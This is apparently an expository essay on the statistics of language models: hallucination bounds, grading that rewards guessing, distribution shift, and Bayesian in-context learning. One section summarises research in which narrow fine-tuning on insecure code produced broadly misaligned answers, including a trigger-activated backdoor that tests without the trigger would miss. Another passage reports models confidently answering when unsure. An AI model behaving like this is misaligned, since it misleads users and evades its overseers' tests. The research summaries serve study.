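Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that the total probability a model places on statements absent from the corpus, which they call its innovation rate, almost characterises hallucination. They work within Kalai and Vempala's framework, where everything in the corpus is true. A falsehood must therefore be an unseen statement, and a model with an innovation rate of zero produces none. For the converse, let K be the largest possible number of true statements and |U| the number of unseen ones. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, each is true with probability at most K/|U|, which gives

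$$E[\text{falsehood rate}]\ \ge\ \text{innovation rate}\times\left(1-\frac{K}{|U|}\right).$$

Suppose K/|U| is one in 10,000 and a model places 20% of its probability on unseen statements. A related bound then guarantees, with 99% probability, that at least 19.8% of its statements are false.

Calibration does not appear in these bounds. Giving up calibration lowers the falsehood rate only if the model also moves probability from unseen statements to recorded ones. Miao and Kearns did this in simulations by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, which made calibration worse and in some cases halved the falsehood rate.

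Corpus size does not appear in Das and Srivastava's bound either. Under the same assumptions, an earlier bound by Kalai and Vempala weakened as the corpus grew, which left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate falsehoods. They could rule this out only by also assuming equal expected probabilities, which Das and Srivastava do not assume. More data can still help indirectly, because it lowers the missing mass and so the probability that a calibrated model places on unseen statements, but the improvement may be slow. If the number of distinct facts in a corpus of size n grows as n to the power 0.8, a corpus 100 times as large reduces the share of facts occurring once by a factor of only 2.5, for example from 20% to 8%.

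"False" also has a narrow meaning in this framework, where a statement is false if it has zero probability under the source distribution. If the source is Wikipedia, for example, a true statement that would never appear there counts as false.

Das and Srivastava tested the relationship on models trained on 2,350 short customer reviews to predict each word from the previous one to six words. They and four language models judged whether each output could be a review. The share of outputs they rejected closely followed the share of outputs that were absent from the training data. This is weak evidence about truth, since the judges assessed only whether a text looked like a review.

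### Unseen statements that are true

The assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true fails for facts with a learnable pattern. A model can learn to compare numbers from examples and then state that 17 is less than 252,395, even if nobody has written that down. Kalai and Vempala exclude such facts from their theorem.

Scientific hypotheses often lie between arbitrary and rule-governed facts. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) divides unseen statements into a small frontier of plausible candidates and a vast remainder. Given the corpus, each candidate is true with a probability between α and β, while the original assumption still applies to the remainder. A discovery is a true statement on the frontier. Kalai and Vempala's assumptions leave almost no probability for discoveries, but Uzunoglu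 and colleagues note that, while they were writing the paper, AI models contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra.

Let ρ be the share of a model's unseen probability that falls outside the frontier. When miscalibration and sampling error are negligible, and the model does not treat frontier statements and recorded ones alike,

$$\alpha(1-\rho)\frac{N_1}{n}\ \le\ E[\text{probability of a discovery}]\ \le\ \beta\,\frac{N_1}{n}.$$

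With 20% of facts occurring once, α = 0.1, β = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, the expected share of discoveries among the model's statements is between 1% and 6%. If every candidate has an even chance of being true, the model should also produce one frontier falsehood for each discovery.

Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas with specified properties and changes to DNA sequences with specified effects. They varied how many training examples appeared only once and counted a proposal as a discovery if it exactly matched a result from after the model's knowledge cutoff. Increasing the number of examples that appeared only once led to more discoveries in both fields, and differences in the diversity of the training data did not explain the effect. The relationship weakened when repeated training made the models' calibration worse. Repeating every fact in the training data to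 reduce false statements may therefore also prevent some discoveries.

### Abstention, retrieval and post-training

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable. A program that answers a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, but it would be a very poor model of the distribution of text. Their lower bound applies to calibrated models, and post-training often worsens calibration, as Kalai and Vempala note for GPT-4 on a multiple-choice test.

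Retrieval searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, supplying facts that the model might otherwise have to guess. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must contradict a document in its prompt, since a developer can check the answer against the document and discard any answer that contradicts it. But a search may find nothing useful, and retrieval does not fix errors such as miscounted letters.

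Other departures from the assumptions make falsehoods more common. Real corpora contain errors, which base models may reproduce, and users' prompts often differ from the training text. To abstain, a model also needs a way to detect doubtful answers, and its internal activations carry some information about whether an answer is correct.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, a guess can gain a point but never lose one. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way. The exception, WildBench, could give partial credit for abstaining.

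Suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. On the other 200, one abstains and the other guesses, with a 20% chance of being right each time. On average, the guesser scores 840 and the abstainer 800, but the guesser also gives 160 wrong answers. Subtracting one point for each wrong answer would reduce the guesser's average score to 680 and leave the abstainer's at 800.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold t and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is q, the expected score from answering is

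$$q-(1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{q-t}{1-t}.$$

Abstaining scores zero, so answering pays only when q exceeds t.

| Threshold t | Penalty | Expected score if q = 0.6 | Expected score if q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3 | −1 |

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the confidence threshold in a test's instructions because the best behaviour depends on it. A model that abstains whenever its confidence is below the stated threshold can do well at every threshold. If the instructions leave out the penalty for wrong answers, a model that often abstains will score higher under some penalties, and a model that rarely abstains will score higher under others.

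They also want this rule in established benchmarks, such as programming and mathematics tests, because a few separate hallucination tests would not outweigh the many scores that reward guessing. The argument shows what developers gain by training models to guess, but it does not measure how much of the guessing in current models comes from this incentive.

### Error and abstention rates in 2026

Some developers now subtract wrong answers from right ones, which sets the penalty at 1 and the threshold at 50%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web page that presents results from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures for an internal set of difficult questions that models answered without web search. Mythos Preview was right on 60.1% and unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27.0% wrong and a net score of 33.1. It gave a wrong answer to about two thirds of the questions it did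 not get right and abstained on the rest. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was right on 41% of the questions.

The testing company Artificial Analysis reports a similar proportion as a "hallucination rate" on its AA-Omniscience benchmark. The newsletter writer karozieminski, in *Is GPT-5.5 Reliable For Citations?*, quotes rates of 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. These are shares of the questions each model did not answer correctly, so a model that was right on 60% of questions and had a rate of 86% would be wrong on about 34% of all questions.

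Recalling more facts does not by itself make a model better at abstaining. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on the same benchmark but 15th for avoiding wrong answers. Anthropic's July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5 describes "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

Comparisons between developers are harder, because each developer chooses its own questions and test conditions. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI does not always properly explain in its GPT-6 Astra report how it ran its evaluations.

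Comparing models from the same company can still show the effect of answering more often. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search. It gave more correct answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. If each model's answers stayed the same but the penalty was 3 or 9 points for each wrong answer, Mythos 5.1 would fall further behind.

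## Prompts unlike the training data

Users' prompts follow a different distribution from the training text, so a low log loss on that kind of text does not guarantee good answers to those prompts. The risk of a bad answer depends on whether the prompt is common in the training distribution, very rare in it, or outside its support, where it has probability zero.

### Familiar prompts in new proportions

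Suppose users send the same kinds of prompt that appear in the corpus, each with the same distribution of continuations, but in different proportions. Let p(x) be the probability of prompt x in training, u(x) its probability in use, and ℓ(x) the model's expected loss on it. The expected loss in use is then

$$E_u[\ell(x)]=\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{u(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(x)=E_p\!\left[\frac{u(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(x)\right].$$

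Statisticians call the ratio u(x)/p(x) an importance weight. A developer who multiplies the loss on each training case by its weight fits the model to the users' mix of prompts without collecting new text.

Weighting training cases to match actual use can greatly increase variance. If a kind of prompt makes up 1 in 10,000 training cases and half of actual use, each of its training cases gets a weight of 0.5/0.0001 = 5,000, while every other case gets about 0.5. In a corpus of a million cases, the 100 cases of this kind carry half the total weight. If losses have a standard deviation of 1 within each kind, the weighted average has a standard error of 0.05, compared with 0.001 for an ordinary average of a million cases. The weighted average is about as precise as an average of 400 cases drawn from actual use.

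Capping the weights reduces the variance but adds bias. With a cap of 100, the corpus gives estimates as precise as those from about 208,000 equally weighted cases, but the rare kind of prompt gets only 2% of the total weight instead of half.

Weighting training examples to match the prompts that users send helps only if the model family is misspecified. In that case, the KL projection (the model in the family closest to the true distribution in KL divergence) depends on the proportions of prompts in the training data, and weighting makes it fit users' prompts better. If the family is well specified, weights only add variance. Collecting more examples of the rare prompts has the same effect as weighting them, without the extra variance. If a prompt x has zero probability p(x) under the training distribution, there are no examples of it to weight.

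### Rare prompts and improbable answers

The training distribution determines the right continuation of a rare prompt, but getting it wrong adds almost nothing to the average loss. Suppose a prompt occurs in one document in a billion, and a model gives its only correct continuation a probability of 1/1,000 instead of 1. The excess loss is about 10 bits each time the prompt occurs, or 0.00000001 bits per document on average.

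McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, predict what models will do when they have learned a task imperfectly. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\ \propto\ P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output}).$$

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so only one message fits a given coded text, and it should not matter how common that message is in ordinary writing. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly treats several messages as possible, and its estimate then shifts towards the more common ones. For example, suppose the model is choosing between the correct message and a wrong one. If it treats the coded text as 20 times as likely to come from the correct message, but the wrong message is 100 times as common in writing, the correct message gets a probability of only 20/120, or 17%.

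McCoy and colleagues tested five models on 11 tasks, most of which a short algorithm can solve. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. It reversed lists of words correctly 97% of the time when the answer was probable and 53% when it was improbable. When it made errors, it often replaced an unusual word with a more likely one, such as "chanted" with "changed".

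The frequency of the task also affected accuracy. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages encoded with letter shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the most common shifts in web text, but under 3% with any other shift. One of its wrong answers was the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. The probability of the input had little effect on tasks other than recalling birthdays, which requires a model to have seen the particular name.

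A preference can also appear when the prompt contains no evidence. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, asked three small models which of 26 possible shifts had produced strings of random letters. All 26 were equally plausible, but each model had its own uneven preferences.

### Reasoning models and altered puzzles

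Training a model to reason before it answers reduces these effects. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. The model did about equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks, although a gap reappeared when the tasks were harder. Its accuracy still depended on the probability of the answer. On shift ciphers, it ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable.

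Extra computation can also hide a difference in difficulty. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but it used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes a similar effect in DeepSeek-R1, which decoded a nonsense message correctly but repeatedly questioned its answer in its written reasoning because the output "does not make sense in English".

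Altered puzzles test the same tendency in more natural language, since the memorised answer to the original puzzle is the probable one. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse's name. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", which removes the trick. They altered 30 riddles this way and tested nine models on them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with extended reasoning switched off.

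| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

When a model could recite more of a riddle from memory, it was more likely to solve the original and to fail the altered version. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop in accuracy from the original riddles to the altered ones.

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, tested eight models with and without written reasoning. Disguising classic probability paradoxes lowered accuracy by over 20% on average. One disguise reverses the answer to the Monty Hall problem, so that the contestant should stay rather than switch. The contestant wants a particular sheep, which is behind one of three doors, with an ordinary sheep and a car behind the others. After the contestant picks a door, the host opens another that hides a sheep. The host cannot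 tell the sheep apart, but happens to reveal the ordinary one.

If the contestant's door hides the wanted sheep, the host must reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car, the host reveals the ordinary sheep only half the time. The contestant's door therefore hides the wanted sheep with probability 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3, so the contestant should stay. Several models gave the classic answer to switch.

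Written reasoning helped on the counterintuitive problems. Models averaged 59% accuracy across all 20, and the best model, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, reached 84%. These problems may be harder for reasons other than unfamiliarity, so the comparison between classic and disguised versions is better evidence about memorised answers. However, some of the stronger models recognised the original problems in the disguised versions.

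Small models still do worse on unfamiliar prompts after reward training. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) gave two reward-trained models premises that contradicted familiar facts. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that models trained on other models' written reasoning chose strategies based partly on irrelevant words in the question, and reasoned too little about unusual arithmetic, such as adding 6 and 3 in base 7.

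None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026, so the size of the effect in those models is uncertain.

### Prompts outside the support

The training distribution doesn't define a correct continuation for a prompt it never produces. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues illustrate this in *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (2024) with strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. If "ab" has probability 1/2, "aabb" 1/4, "aaabbb" 1/8, and so on, two models can match this distribution exactly and still respond differently to a prompt that begins with b.

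| Prompt | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| aa | Writes a or b, each with probability 1/2 | The same |
| b | Adds one a and stops | Adds one b and stops |
| bba | Adds one a and stops | Adds one b and stops |

The first model keeps the numbers of a's and b's equal, while the second never writes an a after a b. Valid strings follow both rules, but no string that starts with "bba" can. By the chain rule, the probability of a string that starts with b is the probability of an initial b times the probabilities of the later letters. An initial b has zero probability in both models, so the later probabilities can take any values without changing the likelihood of a training string.

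The two models have equal loss on any amount of training text and on any test set from the same source, so their responses to "b" are non-identifiable. The rotated attention weights are also non-identifiable, but a user would see the difference between these two models' responses.

Real text includes misspellings and nonsense, so few prompts have a probability of exactly zero. The argument still holds approximately, because changing a model's predictions only on very rare prompts barely affects its loss. Reizinger and colleagues prove a version of this for prompts that contain many worked examples. They swap the order of the two most likely answers and show that the resulting KL divergence can be made arbitrarily small with long enough prompts.

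What a trained model does with such prompts depends on its architecture, the optimiser and the smoothing that results from sharing parameters across contexts. Reizinger and colleagues trained transformers on the strings of a's and b's and tested them on eight-letter prompts that no valid string begins with. Averaged over 20 random seeds, 43.7% of the completed strings had equal numbers of a's and b's, compared with none for untrained networks. The team then trained two more models with an added objective that encouraged equal numbers on such prompts in one and discouraged them in the other. Both reached the same test loss as the original model but produced equal numbers at very different rates.

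*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) compared architectures on six artificial languages. In one language, every string starts with b and contains an even number of a's. When prompts broke the first rule by starting with a, an LSTM, an older design that carries a running summary from token to token, still followed the second rule 86% of the time. Transformers followed it 45% of the time, with large differences between seeds, although the two had almost the same test loss (0.276 and 0.277). The transformers also did worse on ordinary prompts, so the gap was not limited to unfamiliar ones. On four languages with more complex rules, transformers extrapolated best.

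A prompt can also be outside the support because it is too long. The training strings of Reizinger and colleagues had at most 256 letters, so none began with 129 a's. Two models with the same training loss could respond differently to that prompt, since one that had learned to count would add 129 b's, while one that never wrote more than 128 would stop too early. Mészáros and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues (2023), who link transformers' success on longer inputs to whether the task has a short solution in a simple programming language based on transformer operations. Zhou and colleagues also found that transformers struggle with addition and with parity, which means tracking whether a count is odd or even, as Shalizi's even process requires.

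Mészáros and colleagues propose that a rational learner should extrapolate the simplest rules consistent with its data. Their ideal learner is impossible to compute, but they found a similar tendency in a transformer, which learned the easier of two rules first. This preference acts like a prior and helps only when the simpler rule is the one the user wants.

### Broad effects of narrow fine-tuning

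Fine-tuning on one kind of prompt similarly leaves the answers to other prompts undetermined. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write insecure code. According to a Japanese-language summary by Nature Asia (2026), the fine-tuned GPT-4o produced insecure code over 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as proposing that AI should enslave humanity, to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none.

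The fine-tuning data contained no answers to such questions. A model that wrote insecure code and otherwise behaved normally could have fitted the data equally well. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an earlier paper by the same team, reports that the broader effect disappeared when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. One explanation is that insecure code suggests a malicious author unless the user requested it for a class. In another version, the models learned to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger, and they gave misaligned answers to other questions only when it was present. A test without the trigger would miss the change.

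Later work suggests that ordinary training does not easily find the narrower solution. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules on one narrow task. They found no strong run that was generally better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. The models' internal activations before fine-tuning also helped predict which questions they would answer badly afterwards. The starting model therefore seems to influence how the new behaviour spreads, as a prior would.

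The effect has appeared in several model families and sizes, and even when developers train only a very small addition to the weights, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). Its cause is disputed, and its measured size is uncertain. The same paper cites evidence that changing the judge or threshold substantially changes the misalignment rate for the same answers, and that the usual score does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The paper's benchmark therefore compares each fine-tuned model with the original and with one fine-tuned on similar harmless data.

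### Whether an estimator can exceed its data

An estimator contains no information about the world beyond its data and the assumptions built into the fitting procedure. Some people conclude from this that a model trained on human writing cannot surpass the writers.

Tom Cunningham (2025), in *A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs*, makes a more limited argument. Language models have more data than any person but extrapolate from it less well, so they should do better than people on common problems and worse on rare ones. In the formal model, a question q is a list of p features, each 1 or −1, and its answer is a sum of the features multiplied by unknown weights. The weights have independent normal priors with variance σ². After seeing the answers to some questions, a person or a chatbot has an expected squared error on a new one of

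$$\sigma^2\,\lVert (I-P)q\rVert^2,$$

where P projects q onto the space of weighted sums of earlier questions. The error is zero for a question inside that space and grows with distance from it. With 100 features and 60 independent earlier questions, the error averages 40σ² over all possible questions, down from 100σ² with no experience.

The formula supports half of the argument, but not the claim that chatbots extrapolate worse than people. That claim is a separate assumption, because people and chatbots have the same prior in this model and so extrapolate equally well from the same data. The results on the altered riddles support the assumption, although people did worse than chatbots on the original riddles.

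An earlier essay, *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023), gives five ways an imitator can surpass the people it imitates. It can average out their random errors, and it can answer each question as a specialist would. It can combine what different people know. For example, if one person knows that two numbers add up to 10 and another knows that they differ by 4, only someone with both facts can work out that the numbers are 7 and 3. It can have a better prior, and so find patterns in recorded observations that people missed. Finally, it can use tacit knowledge, which people apply but cannot state. Cunningham cites a model trained on human ratings of summaries. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time.

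Whether an imitator surpasses people also depends on how they are compared. Suppose a biologist and a lawyer each have a squared error of 1 in their own field and 9 in the other's. An imitator that answers like the right specialist has an error of 1 everywhere, while each person averages 5 across the two fields. The imitator beats both people overall but only equals the better person on each question. Cunningham uses the term "super-strong" for performance that exceeds the best person's on every question, and argues that it requires combined knowledge, a better prior or tacit knowledge. In 2023, Cunningham found little evidence that imitators performed at a superhuman level.

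In 2026, AI models solved mathematical problems that no person had solved, and contributed to the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Uzunoglu and colleagues mention. Cunningham's unfinished 2025 note lists a cap at human ability among the implications of a satisfying theory. The mathematical results rule out such a cap for current systems. They are also hard to reconcile with poor extrapolation, unless the problems were closer to the training data than they seemed. A new proof may consist largely of familiar steps, but the theory needs a measure of distance from the training data that is chosen before the result is known. Otherwise, it can explain any success as a short extrapolation.

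Finding a proof takes computation but no new observations about the world, because the axioms of mathematics already determine what follows from them. The limit on information therefore does not apply to proofs in the way it applies to arbitrary facts, such as a birthday that the corpus does not record, which no amount of computation can recover.

Reward training and search supply some of that computation, and systems that use them do more than imitate their training data. In search, a model makes many attempts and a checker rejects the failures. If each independent attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a correct proof, 5,000 attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one. In reward training, the results of these checks change the model's weights, so its training data includes outcomes that nobody wrote down.

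Pre-training still matters because search works only if each attempt has a reasonable chance of success. If that chance were one in a trillion, 5,000 attempts would have only about a 5 in a billion chance of solving the problem. A solved problem does not by itself show how much pre-training, reward training and search each contributed. To measure this, researchers would need to give a base model and its reward-trained version the same problems, checker and number of attempts, and then vary the number of attempts. Search and reward training are also less useful when nobody can check an answer soon, as with a forecast for 2050.

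## Examples in the prompt treated as a sample

A prompt can contain information absent from the training corpus, such as the results of coin tosses made this morning. A model that reads them changes its prediction for the next toss, although its weights stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning. In statistical terms, the trained network is itself an estimator, and the examples in the prompt are its sample.

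Xie and colleagues (2022) explained in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference. Dalal and Misra (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, summarise this as inference in a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are random processes driven by an unobserved state. Garg and colleagues (2022) instead studied which simple functions a transformer can learn from examples in its prompt. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, group that study with others in which the network runs a learned algorithm, such as steps resembling gradient descent.

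### The best prediction when sources vary

Suppose each training text comes from one of many sources, such as coins with different biases or writers with different habits. Let π(θ) be the share of texts from source θ, and P_θ(x) the probability that a text from this source begins with x. Dividing the overall probability of x followed by token b by the overall probability of x gives

$$p(b\mid x)=\frac{\sum_\theta \pi(\theta)P_\theta(xb)}{\sum_\theta \pi(\theta)P_\theta(x)}=\sum_\theta \pi(\theta\mid x)\,P_\theta(b\mid x),\qquad \pi(\theta\mid x)=\frac{\pi(\theta)P_\theta(x)}{\sum_{\eta}\pi(\eta)P_{\eta}(x)}.$$

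The posterior predictive distribution p is the only prediction that minimizes expected log loss. It averages the predictions of all the sources, giving more weight to those that are common in training and explain the prompt well. Any other prediction q has an expected log loss higher by KL(p||q). Feder and Urbanke (2026) prove this in *Learning Source Structure* for training sequences that each come from a newly drawn source.

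The mix of sources in the training data acts as the prior. Nobody has to specify it, because training on log loss favors networks whose predictions reflect that mix. The unknown quantity is the source of the text in the prompt. The network's weights are fixed, so this differs from a Bayesian posterior over the weights.

### Three heads in four tosses

For a coin that lands heads with probability θ, a sequence of three heads and one tail has probability θ³(1 − θ). The maximum likelihood estimate of θ is 0.75. If training included coins of every bias in equal proportion, the posterior predictive is

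$$\frac{\int_0^1 \theta^4(1-\theta)\,d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^3(1-\theta)\,d\theta}=\frac{1/30}{1/20}=\frac{2}{3}.$$

The uniform prior gives an estimate of (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), which is add-one smoothing. Other priors give different estimates from the same four tosses.

| Prior | After 3 heads in 4 | After 75 heads in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None (maximum likelihood) | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Uniform | 0.667 | 0.745 |
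| Worth half a head and half a tail | 0.700 | 0.748 |
| Worth 7 heads and 3 tails | 0.714 | 0.745 |
| Bias is 0.2 or 0.8, equally likely | 0.765 | 0.800 |

In the last row, three heads in four tosses are 16 times as likely under a bias of 0.8 as under 0.2, so the prediction is (16 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2)/17. With more tosses, the predictions under the other priors approach 0.75, but this one approaches 0.8 because its prior includes only biases of 0.2 and 0.8.

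Feder and Urbanke trained one small transformer on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8 and another on coins of every bias, then tested both on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. Over 256 predictions, the first network's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the other's. The exact Bayesian predictors for the two priors differed by 2.290 bits on the same tosses, so each network had learned the prior that matched its training coins.

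Small transformers can also match exact Bayesian predictions in less familiar problems. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, gave each sequence a hidden one-to-one pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. After the network has seen four pairs, the other 16 outputs are equally likely for a new input, so the correct uncertainty is exactly 4 bits. The network's uncertainty matched the correct values to within about a thousandth of a bit. It can't have memorised the answers, because there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings and it trained on 100,000.

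### Coin tosses in large language models

Nobody knows the mix of sources in a large language model's training data, so researchers have to measure the model's initial preferences. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) measured them using 50 wordings such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model they tested favoured heads. Base models generally kept giving heads a probability of 60% to 80%, even when told how often the coin landed heads. Post-trained models followed the stated frequency slightly better, mainly for coins that always land on the same side. The preference for heads may still be a reasonable estimate of how people write about tosses, which Wagner and Abend distinguish from how coins land.

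Actual tosses in the prompt worked better than a description. As few as three tosses improved the predictions considerably, though some error remained even after 100. Larger models did not clearly do better, and in the Pythia family the 12-billion-parameter model mostly did worse than smaller ones.

Gupta and colleagues also showed models 50 tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, followed by 50 tosses of a coin that lands heads 25% of the time. A rule that gradually discounts older tosses fitted the models' predictions better than ordinary Bayesian updating. It multiplies the running counts of heads and tails by a factor γ before adding each new toss, so γ = 1 means no discounting. The best-fitting γ was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.47 for its post-trained version. Post-training had the opposite effect on Mistral-7B, where γ rose from 0.69 to 0.91.

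In a long series, an estimate with factor γ is about as noisy as a plain average of (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) tosses, which is about 16 tosses for Llama-3.1-8B and 3 for the post-trained version. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the models' errors to poor priors rather than faulty updating. However, under the fitted rule with γ = 0.88, an initial preference would keep less than a hundred-thousandth of its weight after 100 tosses, so the remaining error could come from discounting earlier tosses. The coin was swapped in this experiment, and a Bayesian who suspects a swap also gives recent tosses more weight, so this discounting is not necessarily irrational.

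In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven post-trained models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Over 100 coin tosses, the smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to one half, while the larger models' estimates frequently moved too far towards 0 or 1. The prompt told the models to predict the next flip, and the guess most likely to be right is always the more common side. Some of the overshoot may therefore come from aiming for the best single guess rather than from a mistake in updating.

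Chlon and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by giving models bare strings of 0s and 1s to continue. After 256 symbols, Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had an expected loss only 0.020 and 0.011 bits above that of a Bayesian predictor whose prior is equivalent to half an observation of 0 and half an observation of 1. These figures include a small adjustment that keeps every probability above zero. Samanta and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 models of these sizes, so how the models are prompted probably matters.

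Short prompts best distinguish Bayesian prediction from maximum likelihood, which gives unseen symbols zero probability. With four possible symbols and four observations, the 7-billion-parameter model's predictions, averaged over orderings, were 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian predictions than to maximum likelihood. By 256 observations, the difference was 0.001 bits. Neither the Bayesian reference nor add-one smoothing was consistently closer to the model's predictions, but add-one smoothing is itself Bayesian prediction with a uniform prior.

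### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, devised a test that does not require knowing the prior. It applies to exchangeable data, whose probability does not depend on their order. By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves like independent draws from a source chosen at random, so the right way to predict it is to average over the possible sources.

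Such a predictor has the martingale property, which means that its expected later prediction equals its current one. After three heads in four tosses, the uniform prior gives heads 2/3. Another head would raise this to 5/7, and a tail would lower it to 4/7. The average, weighted by how likely each toss is, has not moved:

$$\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{5}{7}+\frac{1}{3}\times\frac{4}{7}=\frac{2}{3}.$$

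If the prediction instead moved to 0.8 after a head and 0.5 after a tail, the average would be 0.7. The predictor would then assign heads a higher probability on the toss after next than on the next toss, with no evidence for the difference.

Falck and colleagues had models generate many continuations of a set of observations. They checked whether the average of the generated values drifted, and whether successive values were related as Bayesian prediction requires. A model failed a check if its result fell outside a 95% interval computed from a reference Bayesian predictor.

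| Data in the prompt | Values generated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 coin tosses | 25 | Most models passed; GPT-4 failed for coins with 30% and 50% heads |
| 50 coin tosses | 100 | Failures were more frequent |
| 100 draws from a normal distribution | 50 | All models tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed |
| 80 invented patients, described in words | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed |

The other models were the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, and two sizes of GPT-3. In a separate check on coin tosses, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly with more data than a Bayesian's would. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

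Failing the test has practical consequences. Falck and colleagues imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a model to generate the rest. If the model lacks the martingale property, the generated data can shift the expected result even though it adds no information.

Small errors accumulate in long continuations. If a model has a 1% chance of an error at each step, it has a 22% chance of at least one error in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. Falck and colleagues therefore kept the continuations fairly short and removed outliers. A model that fails the test may still be making some kind of Bayesian prediction. People who write down invented tosses may avoid long runs of heads, and a model that had learned this would be right not to treat written tosses as exchangeable.

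Passing the martingale test is weak evidence too, because a rule can have the martingale property and still depend on the order of the tosses. The forgetting rule that Gupta and colleagues fitted does both. If m is its current estimate, S the sum of its discounted counts and γ the discount factor, the expected next estimate is (γSm + m)/(γS + 1) = m, but recent tosses count for more. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (2026) explains that the martingale property guarantees exchangeability only in the limit of a long sequence. A model that generated its own tosses by the forgetting rule would eventually produce only heads or only tails, and the order of identical tosses makes no difference.

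### Order and position

Chlon and colleagues trace order effects to positional encoding, the signal that gives a transformer the position of each token. They trained small transformers on coin tosses, using four different encodings or none. Reordering the tosses changed the predictions with every encoding, but without one, any change was within rounding error.

Restarting the position numbers at each example in an existing Qwen2.5 model cut the variance between orderings by a factor of about 21 when the examples were exchangeable, though the loss rose slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636 nats. In a task where the first example had a special role, the loss rose from 0.12 to 0.66 nats. Removing position information therefore makes a model less sensitive to the order of its examples but worsens its performance on tasks that depend on order.

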